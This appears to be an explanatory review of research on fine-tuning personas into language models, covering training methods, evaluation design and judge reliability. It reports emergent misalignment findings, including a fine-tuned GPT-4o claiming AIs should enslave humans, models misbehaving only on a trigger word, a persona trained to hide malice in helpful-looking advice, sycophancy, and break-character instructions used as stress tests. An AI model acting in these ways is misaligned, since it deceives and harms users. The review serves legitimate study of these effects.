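# How well fine-tuning installs a coherent persona in language models beyond surface cues

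## What does it mean to fine-tune a persona into a language model?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples after its main training. Developers use it to teach models a task or an output format, and also to give them a character, or persona, so that a chatbot comes across as warm, sarcastic, cautious or poetic to every user. Getting a model to sound like the character is easier than establishing that it also behaves as the character would in situations the training examples didn't cover.

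In this research, "persona" describes a model's behaviour and assumes nothing about an inner life. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that fits a brief description in ordinary language, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". A trait is one disposition within a persona. To measure a persona, researchers sample many answers on some subject and calculate the elicitation rate, the share of answers that show the persona. A second language model, the judge, usually classifies the answers.

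### From predicted text to an assistant

Training begins with an enormous body of text. The model receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model, called a base model, generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating.

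A base model has already learned a good deal about characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah illustrate this in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation requires some representation of what David wants, and the same is true of speeches, forum arguments and novels.

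A base model has not been trained to answer users. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large base model, which names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. An instruction-tuned model names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. Developers produce this change by training the model further on conversations, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The model then replies by continuing the assistant's part of the conversation. Marks and colleagues propose that this later training selects and refines one character out of the many the base model can produce. Their hypothesis is disputed, but whether or not it is right, persona fine-tuning usually starts from a model that is polite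 and even-tempered by default, and has to move it away from that default.

### Prompting, steering and training

The easiest way to induce a persona is the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Lambert gives the example of telling a model that it is a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the persona depends on that text remaining in the input. In the lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert judges that prompting gets "shockingly far" but is "not stable".

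Activation steering works inside the network. As text passes through a model, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A researcher records the activations while the model produces answers that show a trait, records them again for answers that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a vector v, which the researcher adds back during generation:

h′ = h + c·v

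Here h is the layer's normal activation and c sets the strength. Mukherjee and colleagues built such vectors from unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions and added them to a model that had received no unsafe training. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, while steering at early and late layers often produced few. The best-known public demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that ran for a day in 2024 with its internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge. The intervention applied to every answer, even when the bridge was irrelevant.

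Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the persona needs no prompt or steering vector afterwards. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found that characters trained this way also held up better than prompted or steered ones when users tried to break them. But fine-tuning specifies the character less clearly than a system prompt that describes it in words, because a fine-tuning set usually contains only examples. Many descriptions fit any finite set of examples, including some that mention only vocabulary.

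### What the two training methods reward

Take a developer who wants a cautious financial adviser and has a few thousand questions about money to work with.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer pairs each question x with one model answer y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and minimises

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For example, if a user asks whether to put all their savings into a single share and the answer in the training data begins "I would keep six months of expenses aside first", training makes each of those words more probable given the question and the words before it. Fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training, except that, as Lambert explains, developers mask the question so that the model learns to produce the replies and not the users' queries. The loss has no term for the reason behind the answer, so an update can lower it by making caution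 more probable whenever money is at risk or by making "I would keep" more probable after the word "savings".

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human ratings. Let g(answer) stand for the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become than it was under a frozen reference copy of the model. Then

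loss = −log σ(β·(g(chosen) − g(rejected)))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given gap. For example, the chosen answer advises keeping a reserve, the rejected one recommends buying the share at once, and training widens the gap between them.

The pressure on a pair of answers fades as training raises the chosen answer's g above the rejected answer's. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both g values are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1, the chosen answer's g rises to 5, and the rejected answer's falls to −5. The loss is then about 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's update has a larger weight the more wrongly the model ranks the two answers. In this example, the weight on the pair's next update has dropped from 0.5 to about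 0.27.

DPO trains on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so what they share largely cancels. This helps if the answers differ only in caution. If the cautious answers are also longer, or always open with the same phrase, training reinforces those features just as it reinforces caution.

### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight of a model takes a lot of memory and leaves a full-sized copy for every character. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to each chosen weight matrix W:

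W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is a small number picked in advance, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 64, B and A each hold 4096 × 64 = 262,144 numbers, for a total of 524,288, or about 3% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank r times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An adapter can also be swapped or removed without changing the underlying model.

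LoRA restricts how fine-tuning can change a weight matrix. At rank 64, the addition can move the matrix's output in at most 64 independent directions out of 4096. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, but their tasks were things like writing database queries and summarising conversations, so their results don't settle what rank a persona needs.

### Where character training came from

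Developers had broad aims for their assistants' conduct early on, which Lambert traces to a 2021 Anthropic paper that set "helpful, honest, and harmless" as the target. Character training became a separate stage with Claude 3. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the procedure. Staff wrote a list of traits in the first person, including a willingness to look at things from many perspectives and still disagree. The model generated user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several replies to each message with the traits in view, and ranked its replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on those rankings and used it to shape Claude. The process used no human ratings, although researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

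Anthropic said the reason for the exercise was that traits determine how a model reacts to new and difficult situations. That is a claim about generalisation, and the post contains no measurements to support it.

Outsiders could not check it either. Interconnects' *Character training*, a newsletter post from early 2025, called the subject "effectively non-existent on the web". Part of the problem for open work on post-training generally was money. Lambert notes that open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Maiya and colleagues published the first open implementation in late 2025, using rank-64 adapters on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained eleven personas on each of three models, a comparison that small models and adapters make affordable outside a large company. Public weights also let researchers save checkpoints, read activations and take an adapter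 apart, none of which an outsider can do with a commercial chatbot. However, most of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones most people use.

### The unsafe persona as a test case

Many experiments on how personas spread train an undesirable character. They build on a finding called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same flawed code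 when the user had explicitly asked for it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. Other groups later got similar results with bad medical advice and reckless sports advice, and much of the subsequent work uses these data sets to train the "unsafe" persona.

The unsafe persona is convenient to study because ordinary models almost never show it, so any appearance counts as an effect. But results from it may not hold for benign characters, and there are already signs that they do not fully carry over to other personas. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only a model's last three layers, the unsafe persona stayed strong on the subject it was trained on but spread less to others. The choice of layers made little difference for a sycophantic persona, and the model flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the training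 subject. Both personas are faults, and a poetic or cautious character differs from them even more than they differ from each other.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured spillover, which is change in a trait that wasn't being trained. Under SFT, how much training trait A raised trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with how much training B raised A. Experiments that train a worrying trait may therefore be a poor guide to which harmless traits lead to it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) go further in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. If they are right, a large part of the literature on unsafe models is only indirect evidence about character training.

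### What the training may have produced

If the developer's cautious adviser now gives careful answers to new questions about savings and shares, at least three different outcomes of fine-tuning could explain those answers.

The model may have learned a keyword association, in which words such as "invest" or "savings" trigger the careful phrasing even when the user only wants to know where the word "invest" comes from. The caution would then disappear when a user describes a reckless plan in words that the training set never used. Models can learn a dependence this narrow, since Betley and colleagues report fine-tuned models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word.

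The training may instead have produced a habit tied to a particular format or prompt. The adviser would then be careful about any subject when the exchange resembles the training data, such as a short question answered in two paragraphs under the same system prompt, but would revert to the default assistant when asked for a table or code. Format had a large effect in Betley and colleagues' experiments. Asking for answers in a Python template, which is closer to the coding tasks in the training set, raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions.

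The remaining possibility is that the model learns a broad disposition, which is what "coherent persona" means. A model with a cautious disposition would be cautious in both its words and its choices whenever the situation calls for it, even without the training cues. If told to clear out a company's old files, it would make a backup before deleting anything, even though no training example mentioned files. There is some evidence that benign training can at least partly instill such a disposition. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid risk also did so with stakes and resources beyond the core tests with money, and that Gemma models took up the character much more readily than Qwen models.

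A single adapter can also combine these outcomes. It might produce a strong verbal habit and a broad tendency towards caution that is too weak to show on its own. Its elicitation rate on questions about money would then look the same as that of a model with only the habit.

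## How can a coherent persona be told apart from keyword associations?

Researchers can't observe a persona directly, so they use a score computed from the model's answers as a stand-in. In *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, Luz de Araujo (2025) uses "requirement" for the quality developers want and "specification" for its measurable stand-in. Construct validity is how well the specification captures the requirement. For example, "careful with money" is a requirement, and "gives a cautious answer to at least 80% of these 200 questions about savings" is a specification for it. A model could meet that specification just by reacting to the word "savings".

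Fine-tuning can widen this gap, since a model may learn to meet the specification without getting better at the requirement. Luz de Araujo's thesis describes earlier work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models fine-tuned on examples that defeated known shortcuts improved on those kinds of example but often failed on kinds they hadn't seen. The thesis therefore proposes measuring how fine-tuning affects performance on specifications that weren't used in training. For a persona, that means testing with questions that lack the surface cues shared by the training examples.

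### Moving away from the training examples

The table lists six ways a test of the cautious financial adviser can depart from the training examples, roughly from weak to strong.

| Change | Example | What a cautious answer makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question about shares in other words | Dependence on exact phrasing |
| New subject | Buying a used car from a stranger | Dependence on the language of investing |
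| New format | A budget in a table, or code that moves funds between accounts | Dependence on short prose answers |
| Removed or conflicting prompt | No system prompt, or one that describes a carefree assistant | Dependence on the training prompt |
| Pressure to drop the persona | The user tells the model to stop acting and be itself | Role-play that ends on request |
| Costly choice | The model controls a budget and can score higher on its task by gambling it | Caution in words only |

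The order isn't strict, because a model could resist a user who tells it to stop acting and still lose its caution when filling in a table.

Existing studies cover different parts of this range. Li and colleagues paraphrased test questions, appended random tokens to them, and rewrote advice in the training data as code with the same content. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) compared the same prompted persona across survey answers, essays, social media posts, single replies and longer conversations.

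To test the persona under pressure, Maiya and colleagues added to each question one of eight instructions to break character. In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the fine-tuned model had to continue after the user asked to hear more. That first reply was in the ordinary assistant's voice, which the fine-tuned model could have simply continued. Their revealed-preference scores, which are used to infer traits from the model's choices, come closer to testing values, but the model doesn't have to give anything up when it chooses one trait over another.

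### Separating the word from the situation

Questions on a new subject may still contain keywords from the fine-tuning data. If questions about used cars include "invest" or "savings", a model that reacts only to those words would appear to have generalised. Varying the keyword and the situation independently addresses this directly.

In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes two models to be careful with money, and nearly every training question contains the word "savings". The test has four groups of questions, and each percentage is the share of answers in a group that urge financial caution.

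| Keyword | Relevant situation | Example question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Should I put my savings into my cousin's food truck? | 90% | 92% |
| Absent | Present | My cousin wants everything I have for a food truck. Do I say yes? | 12% | 84% |
| Present | Absent | What is the Portuguese word for "savings"? | 88% | 9% |
| Absent | Absent | How do I keep basil alive indoors? | 10% | 5% |

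A test made only of questions like those in the first group would find almost no difference between the models, but the other three groups show that the models have learned different things.

The keyword effect is the average change in the rate when the keyword is added and the situation stays the same. For Model A, the change is 90 − 12 = 78 points when money is at stake and 88 − 10 = 78 points when it isn't, so the effect is 78. The situation effect is the average change when the situation becomes relevant and the keyword stays the same. For Model A, the change is 90 − 88 = 2 points with the keyword and 12 − 10 = 2 points without it, so the effect is 2. Model A therefore has a keyword association. For Model B, the keyword adds 8 points in one case and 4 in the other, an average of 6, while the situation adds 83 and 79, an average of 81. Model B therefore responds mostly to what is at stake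 and slightly to the keyword.

Model A's situation effect of 2 points is indistinguishable from zero, because with 200 independent answers in each group its standard error is about 2.2 points. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent, so 200 answers to ten questions would be much weaker evidence than 200 answers to 200 questions.

The averages can also mislead. Suppose Model C shows caution in 90% of answers when both the keyword and the situation are present, 12% when only the situation is, 11% when only the keyword is, and 10% when neither is. It has learned to be cautious only when both conditions hold, but its average effects are 39.5 points for the keyword and 40.5 for the situation, so it looks like an even mixture of the two models above. Studies should therefore report all four rates.

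The design works best for traits that only some situations call for, such as caution. A poetic persona should be poetic about basil too, so poetry in the last group is not a fault. For that persona, it is more useful to compare questions with and without the training cues. Researchers also have to guess which cue to vary. If Model B's caution depended on whether a question mentioned a relative, varying "savings" would not reveal that.

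### Turning answers into numbers

The percentages above are elicitation rates, the share of answers that fit the persona, and they depend on which answers are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues have their judge sort answers into those that fit the persona, those that don't, and degenerate ones that are incoherent or badly repetitive. They include all three in the total, so if 130 of 200 answers fit, 40 don't and 30 are degenerate, the rate is 65%. Leaving out the degenerate answers would raise it to 76%. They discard any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the answers are degenerate, since a broken model can't show much of a persona. They also convert rates to a probit scale when they compare subjects.

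The judge uses a separate checklist for each subject. For example, "unsafe" includes leaving out a necessary warning in medicine, and encouraging a beginner to skip protective gear in extreme sports. So a difference in rates between two subjects may come partly from differences in their checklists.

Reusens and colleagues count neutral answers as inconsistent, on the grounds that a consistent persona has to be visible in the answers. Their main measure is entropy, which is 0 when all of a persona's answers receive the same label and 1 when the labels are spread evenly. Entropy doesn't depend on which label the answers receive, so a model that was told to be sad but gave only cheerful answers would score as perfectly consistent. For this reason, they also report the trait that each persona actually showed.

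The Trait Expression Score measures strength. A judge rates an answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), and the researcher uses the probabilities the judge assigns to every possible score instead of the one it prints. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, who took the measure from earlier work on persona vectors, compute

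TES = Σₛ s·pₛ / Σₛ pₛ

where s runs from 0 to 100 and pₛ is the judge's probability for score s. Suppose that the judge puts probability 0.5 on a score of 80, 0.3 on 70, 0.1 on 20, and the remaining 0.1 on words that aren't scores. The top line is 40 + 21 + 2 = 63, the bottom line is 0.9, and the TES is 70. If the valid scores have a total probability below 0.25, Su and colleagues drop the answer. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a variant that considers only the judge's twenty likeliest tokens.

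An average TES combines how often a model shows a behaviour with how strongly it shows it. A model that scores 50 on every answer has the same average as one that scores 100 on half its answers and 0 on the rest, though the second might be switching between two behaviours. Su and colleagues trained models to switch behaviours on a cue, and compared scores with and without it. The scores stayed near the baseline without the cue and rose sharply with it, a difference that a single average over both conditions would have hidden.

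A classifier gives a third kind of measure. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to assign each answer to one of their eleven personas. Precision is the share of answers labelled "sarcastic" that came from the sarcastic model, and recall is the share of the sarcastic model's answers that received that label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

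Macro-F1 is the plain average of the personas' F1 scores, so a persona with few answers counts as much as one with many. Suppose a classifier labels 100 answers each from a sarcastic, a humorous and a poetic model. It labels 25 sarcastic answers as humorous, 25 humorous answers as sarcastic, and all the poetic ones correctly. Precision, recall and therefore F1 are 0.75 for sarcasm and humour, and 1 for poetry. The macro-F1 is (0.75 + 0.75 + 1) / 3, or about 0.83.

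That number measures how well the classifier can tell the personas apart. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the sarcastic answers were out of character, because two personas can produce similar answers while each still fits its description.

### When the measure has the same weakness as the model

A classifier trained on a persona's chat answers can learn the persona's characteristic words, and it will then give a high score to a fine-tuned model that has learned only those words. Maiya and colleagues trained their classifier on answers to 500 ordinary questions and tested it on answers to the same questions with an added instruction to break character. A high F1 on that test is good evidence that the voice survived the instruction, but weak evidence about anything beyond the voice. None of the eleven labels is for the ordinary assistant, so even an answer that has lost its persona must be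 given one of them.

Surface form alone can separate personas. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) prompted models to play eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, and compared the conversations using only their sequences of two to four characters. Their measure is the probability that two conversations from the same persona are more alike than two from different personas, so 0.5 is chance. The average was near chance with ordinary descriptions in the prompt, but rose to a moderate level when the prompt instead specified how often the customer should hedge, apologise or use filler words. Every persona went through the same scenarios, so differences in subject couldn't explain the result, and when the researchers shuffled the persona labels, the measure fell back to about 0.5.

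Konnelly and colleagues wouldn't regard this as a defect, because they follow a sociolinguistic tradition in which a persona consists entirely of recurring choices of style. That view is reasonable for simulated customers, which are meant to sound like different people. It suits the financial adviser badly, because a user could lose money by following an adviser that sounds prudent but recommends the food truck.

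One way to test how much a measure depends on vocabulary is to remove the vocabulary and measure again. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, did this for language models that infer personality traits from people's writing. They kept function words such as "the" and "not", words for emotion and styles of thinking, punctuation and emoji, and replaced everything else with underscores. They then compared the models' labels from before and after masking with the writers' questionnaire results.

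The effect of masking varied by trait. In 226 student introductions, the correlation for extraversion fell from 0.226 to 0.062, so the model had relied largely on what students wrote about, perhaps their sports and social plans. In 2,468 essays, the correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.220 to 0.121, while the one for agreeableness barely changed, from 0.151 to 0.150. All of these correlations were weak even before masking, and the texts were written by people, not fine-tuned models. But a researcher could easily apply the same procedure to a fine-tuned model by masking the persona's characteristic words in its answers and checking whether a classifier or judge still recognises the persona. If so, recognition doesn't depend on those words, although it may depend on other features of style that the mask left in place.

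Telling a judge to ignore the subject matter is no substitute for masking. When Harbison and Goel instructed models to rely on linguistic evidence, the share of explanations for extraversion labels that cited only such evidence rose from 50% to 68%, but the labels themselves did not consistently improve across models.

### How far judges agree with people

The judge is usually a language model, so it matters whether people would give similar scores. Li and colleagues drew 200 answers at random, scored them by hand for how "evil" they were, and found a correlation of about 0.60 between their scores and the judge's. Judges from different companies agreed with each other about as closely on 1,000 answers. Li and colleagues treat this as general evidence that the judge is reliable. A correlation of 0.60 means that the judge's scores account for a little over a third of the variation in the human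 scores. That is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of answers, provided the judge's errors are random, but poor for deciding whether one particular answer is in character.

Other studies report much higher figures, partly because they test the judge on easier cases. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people agreed with the judge 91% of the time about which of two answers showed more of a trait. The researchers used only pairs in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70, which excluded borderline answers. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 with experts on 200 answers selected to cover the whole range of each trait. A high correlation is easier to reach when answers vary widely than when most are similar.

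Selection doesn't explain everything, though. *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of role-playing agents with memory, found correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 between its judge and two annotators on 200 randomly sampled queries, close to the 0.88 between the annotators. Some personas are also easier to judge than others. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.65 between its judge and one rater for a "frustrated" persona, and 0.96 for a "Chinese" one. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.86 for "frustrated" and 0.97 for "Chinese", so frustration was harder for people to judge as well.

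The choice of human raters can matter more than the choice of judge model. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Depending on the quality being rated, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest, so they were apparently rating something different from what the experts rated. The study didn't test personas, but the same thing could happen with them, since a therapist and a casual user may understand a word like "caring" differently.

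Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 151 people and three LLM judges to rate the behaviour of 25 models. Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. One source of disagreement appears in the verbosity ratings, which correlated with the number of words in a model's answers at 0.87 for the judges but only 0.44 for people. People seem to have rated unwanted elaboration, while the judges rated something close to word count. A persona that merely makes answers longer could therefore score higher with such judges.

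Asking the model about itself doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, models' descriptions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings. For responsiveness, a broad helpfulness factor, self-descriptions correlated more strongly with LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). A researcher who checked these self-descriptions only against LLM judges would have missed how poorly they match human ratings.

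### What a sound study needs

The first control is the original model, before fine-tuning, which should answer every test question that the fine-tuned model answers. This is essential for traits like caution, because ordinary assistants already tend to recommend an emergency fund. If the original model does so in 70% of answers and the fine-tuned model in 84%, the gain is 14 points. In a two-by-two test, the original model's rate has to be subtracted separately for each group, because that model is probably cautious about food trucks but not about basil.

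The natural second comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the original model prompted to adopt the persona. It shows whether the judge can recognise the persona at all on these questions, and how much of the effect a few sentences of instruction can achieve without training. Maiya and colleagues included both prompted and steered models for this reason.

The test questions should be neutral, giving the model a chance to show the trait without asking for it. "Give me some cautious advice" would draw caution from almost any model. Mukherjee and colleagues use questions independent of the persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* keeps its neutral evaluation questions separate from those used to find its vectors, and scores coherence separately from the trait. It also tests steering with random vectors and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. Both had almost no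 effect, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. The nearest equivalent for fine-tuning would be a second model trained on the same questions with ordinary answers of similar length and format. Any change that appears in both models comes from something other than the persona.

Several judges are better than one, especially if they come from different developers. Contreras barred each judge from rating models made by its own company. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) had two judges score the same answers from a third model, so neither graded itself. Maiya and colleagues were less careful, using GLM 4.5 Air both to write the in-character answers that their models learned from and later to judge which answers were more coherent. They acknowledge that their model-based evaluations may introduce bias and circularity, and call for human raters and replication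 with other judges.

Repeating a judgement with the same judge is a much weaker check. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examined two small judges that researchers can run locally, and concluded that a judge can be highly stable across runs while agreeing only modestly with people. Even a panel of different judges may all favour long or enthusiastic answers, and their agreement with one another would not reveal this bias. Only human ratings can reveal it, and they need to cover a random sample of answers, including borderline ones, and come with a clear description of the raters.

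## How well does character training work in models under ten billion parameters?

Most of the public evidence on character training in small models comes from Maiya and colleagues, who fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight of their eleven personas are mainly ways of talking: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are closer to values. "Flourishing" is candid and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" is gentle towards all living beings, and "misalignment" hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

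### From ten sentences to a training set

A persona begins as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* later tested this way of describing a character, using a different recipe on four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. On all four, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures that begin "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control".

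The first training stage, distillation, transfers the persona from a stronger model. For every statement in the constitution, Maiya and colleagues wrote five user messages and had Llama 3.3 70B generate another 45, for a total of about 500 messages per persona. They added general questions from a public data set. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered all of these with the constitution in its system prompt. Before each answer, it generated private reasoning that began with a reminder to express its traits. The student, the small model being trained, answered the same messages without the constitution. DPO then raised the probability of the teacher's answers relative to the student's own. The training examples left out the system prompt and the reasoning, so the student had to learn to express the persona given only the user's message.

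The loss had two additional terms. An SFT term, weighted at 0.1, helps keep the chosen answers probable, since DPO alone can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers while making both less likely. The other term penalised large shifts from the student's original predictions at each token.

Different models wrote the two answers in each DPO pair, so the answers differ in much more than persona. Before training, Llama answered a question about a neighbour's barking dog with six numbered points. After distillation, the nonchalant version answered in three chatty paragraphs. Length and layout changed along with attitude, and DPO rewards all three changes.

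*Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, a blog post that replicated the pipeline, suggests that style is the easier thing to learn from such pairs. Its author built pairs the same way for a sycophantic persona, trained a reward model to score answers, and optimised Llama 3.1 8B for high scores. The answers became short and repetitive, with stock openings. The author concluded that the reward model had become a style classifier. DPO has no separate reward model, but it also learns from the contrast between the two answers in each pair.

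### Training on the model's own words

The second stage, introspection, is SFT on text that the distilled student produces about its own character. Maiya and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the student's answers to each of ten prompts, which asked for things like a letter to an earlier version of itself or a Wikipedia-style biography. They also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which the student played both sides. In half, the two copies could talk about anything, and in the other half the system prompt invited them to reflect on themselves. The 12,000 transcripts contain about 8 million tokens, compared with about 6 million in the distillation data.

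This text is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves open. The nonchalant Llama's biography, for example, turned its name into an acronym for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, which made the model less likely to become repetitive from training on its own output. The released persona is a linear merge of the adapters from the two stages.

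Maiya and colleagues revised the constitutions after testing early models, and used their revealed-preference test to guide the wording. Good results on that test are therefore partly due to these revisions.

### Choosing between two traits

In the revealed-preference test, the system prompt names two traits from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user message, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which trait the answer shows. Maiya and colleagues ran 25,000 rounds, counted the trait the judge picked as the winner of each round, and converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

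If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each round, points move from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. If "gentle" stands at 1,200 and "blunt" at 1,000, the formula gives "gentle" a 76% chance of winning. With a step size of 32, a common choice in chess, "gentle" gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. The 144 traits form 10,296 possible pairs, so each pair came up only two or three times on average, but each trait took part in about 350 rounds.

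Before training, Qwen more often came across as methodical and formal, Llama as colloquial, and Gemma as excitable and even anxious. Training on the "loving" constitution raised the average rank correlation between their trait ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, from 0.44 to 0.87. The ratings also spread out, so the models' preferences became stronger as well as more similar.

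The test can distinguish related personas. "Flourishing" and "loving" both lowered traits such as arrogance, but "flourishing" moved the model towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while "loving" made it more gentle and contemplative. "Misalignment" had roughly the opposite effect to both, making the model more argumentative and less remorseful.

Maiya and colleagues put particular weight on the decline of opposing traits. They argue that because the constitutions describe only desired behaviour, this decline shows that the models learned "the spirit of the constitution as opposed to just the letter". But some of the constitutions also describe behaviour to avoid. The loving one commits the model to "avoiding harshness or judgment", the nonchalant one rejects overly formal language, and the misaligned one discourages empathy. Some traits also have to fall under Elo scoring, because every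 point that one trait gains comes from another. The useful evidence is therefore which traits fell, and a drop in arrogance after training on "loving" is consistent with the model having learned the character as a whole.

The test also can't distinguish a choice from a fixed habit. A model that ignored the instruction and wrote lovingly every time would still score highly on "gentle", because the judge only decides which of two words fits the answer better. To check that the preferences were stable, Maiya and colleagues used a version of the prompt that told models to choose a trait at random. But preferences that persist under that instruction would suggest a default manner at least as much as a considered choice. The convergence of the three models also has a simple explanation, since all three learned from the same teacher's answers.

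### Asking the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues compare a superficial persona to an actor's performance on stage. They reason that if training produces more than a performance, it should replace the model's idea of how the assistant behaves when it isn't playing a role. They tested this by instructing models to break character.

Personas induced by system prompts were the easiest to break, and the models often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the best average across the three models, and using both stages worked better than distillation alone. The comparison with steering depends on how well the researchers chose its strength, which they set by hand at 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They reasonably count the difficulty of choosing this value as a drawback of steering,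 but a better setting might have improved the result for Qwen.

Some of the eight instructions tell the model to be itself, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." If training has made sarcasm the model's default, a sarcastic answer follows that instruction. Others call for a particular manner, such as "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY", and a model that is still sarcastic has failed to follow a clear instruction. The classifier counts both answers as successes, so the average score combines a changed default with a loss of control over style. A developer would probably want only the changed default.

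System prompts are also at a disadvantage here, because an instruction to ignore earlier stylistic instructions cancels the text that created the persona. A prompted model that drops the persona is doing what the user asked. The result still shows that trained personas don't depend on such text, which matters if users may try to remove the persona.

The second-turn test, in which the fine-tuned model continues from an ordinary assistant's reply, avoids this problem because nobody asks the model to change its style. The classifier's F1 was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after distillation alone, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. The models trained with distillation alone more often returned to the assistant's voice already in the conversation.

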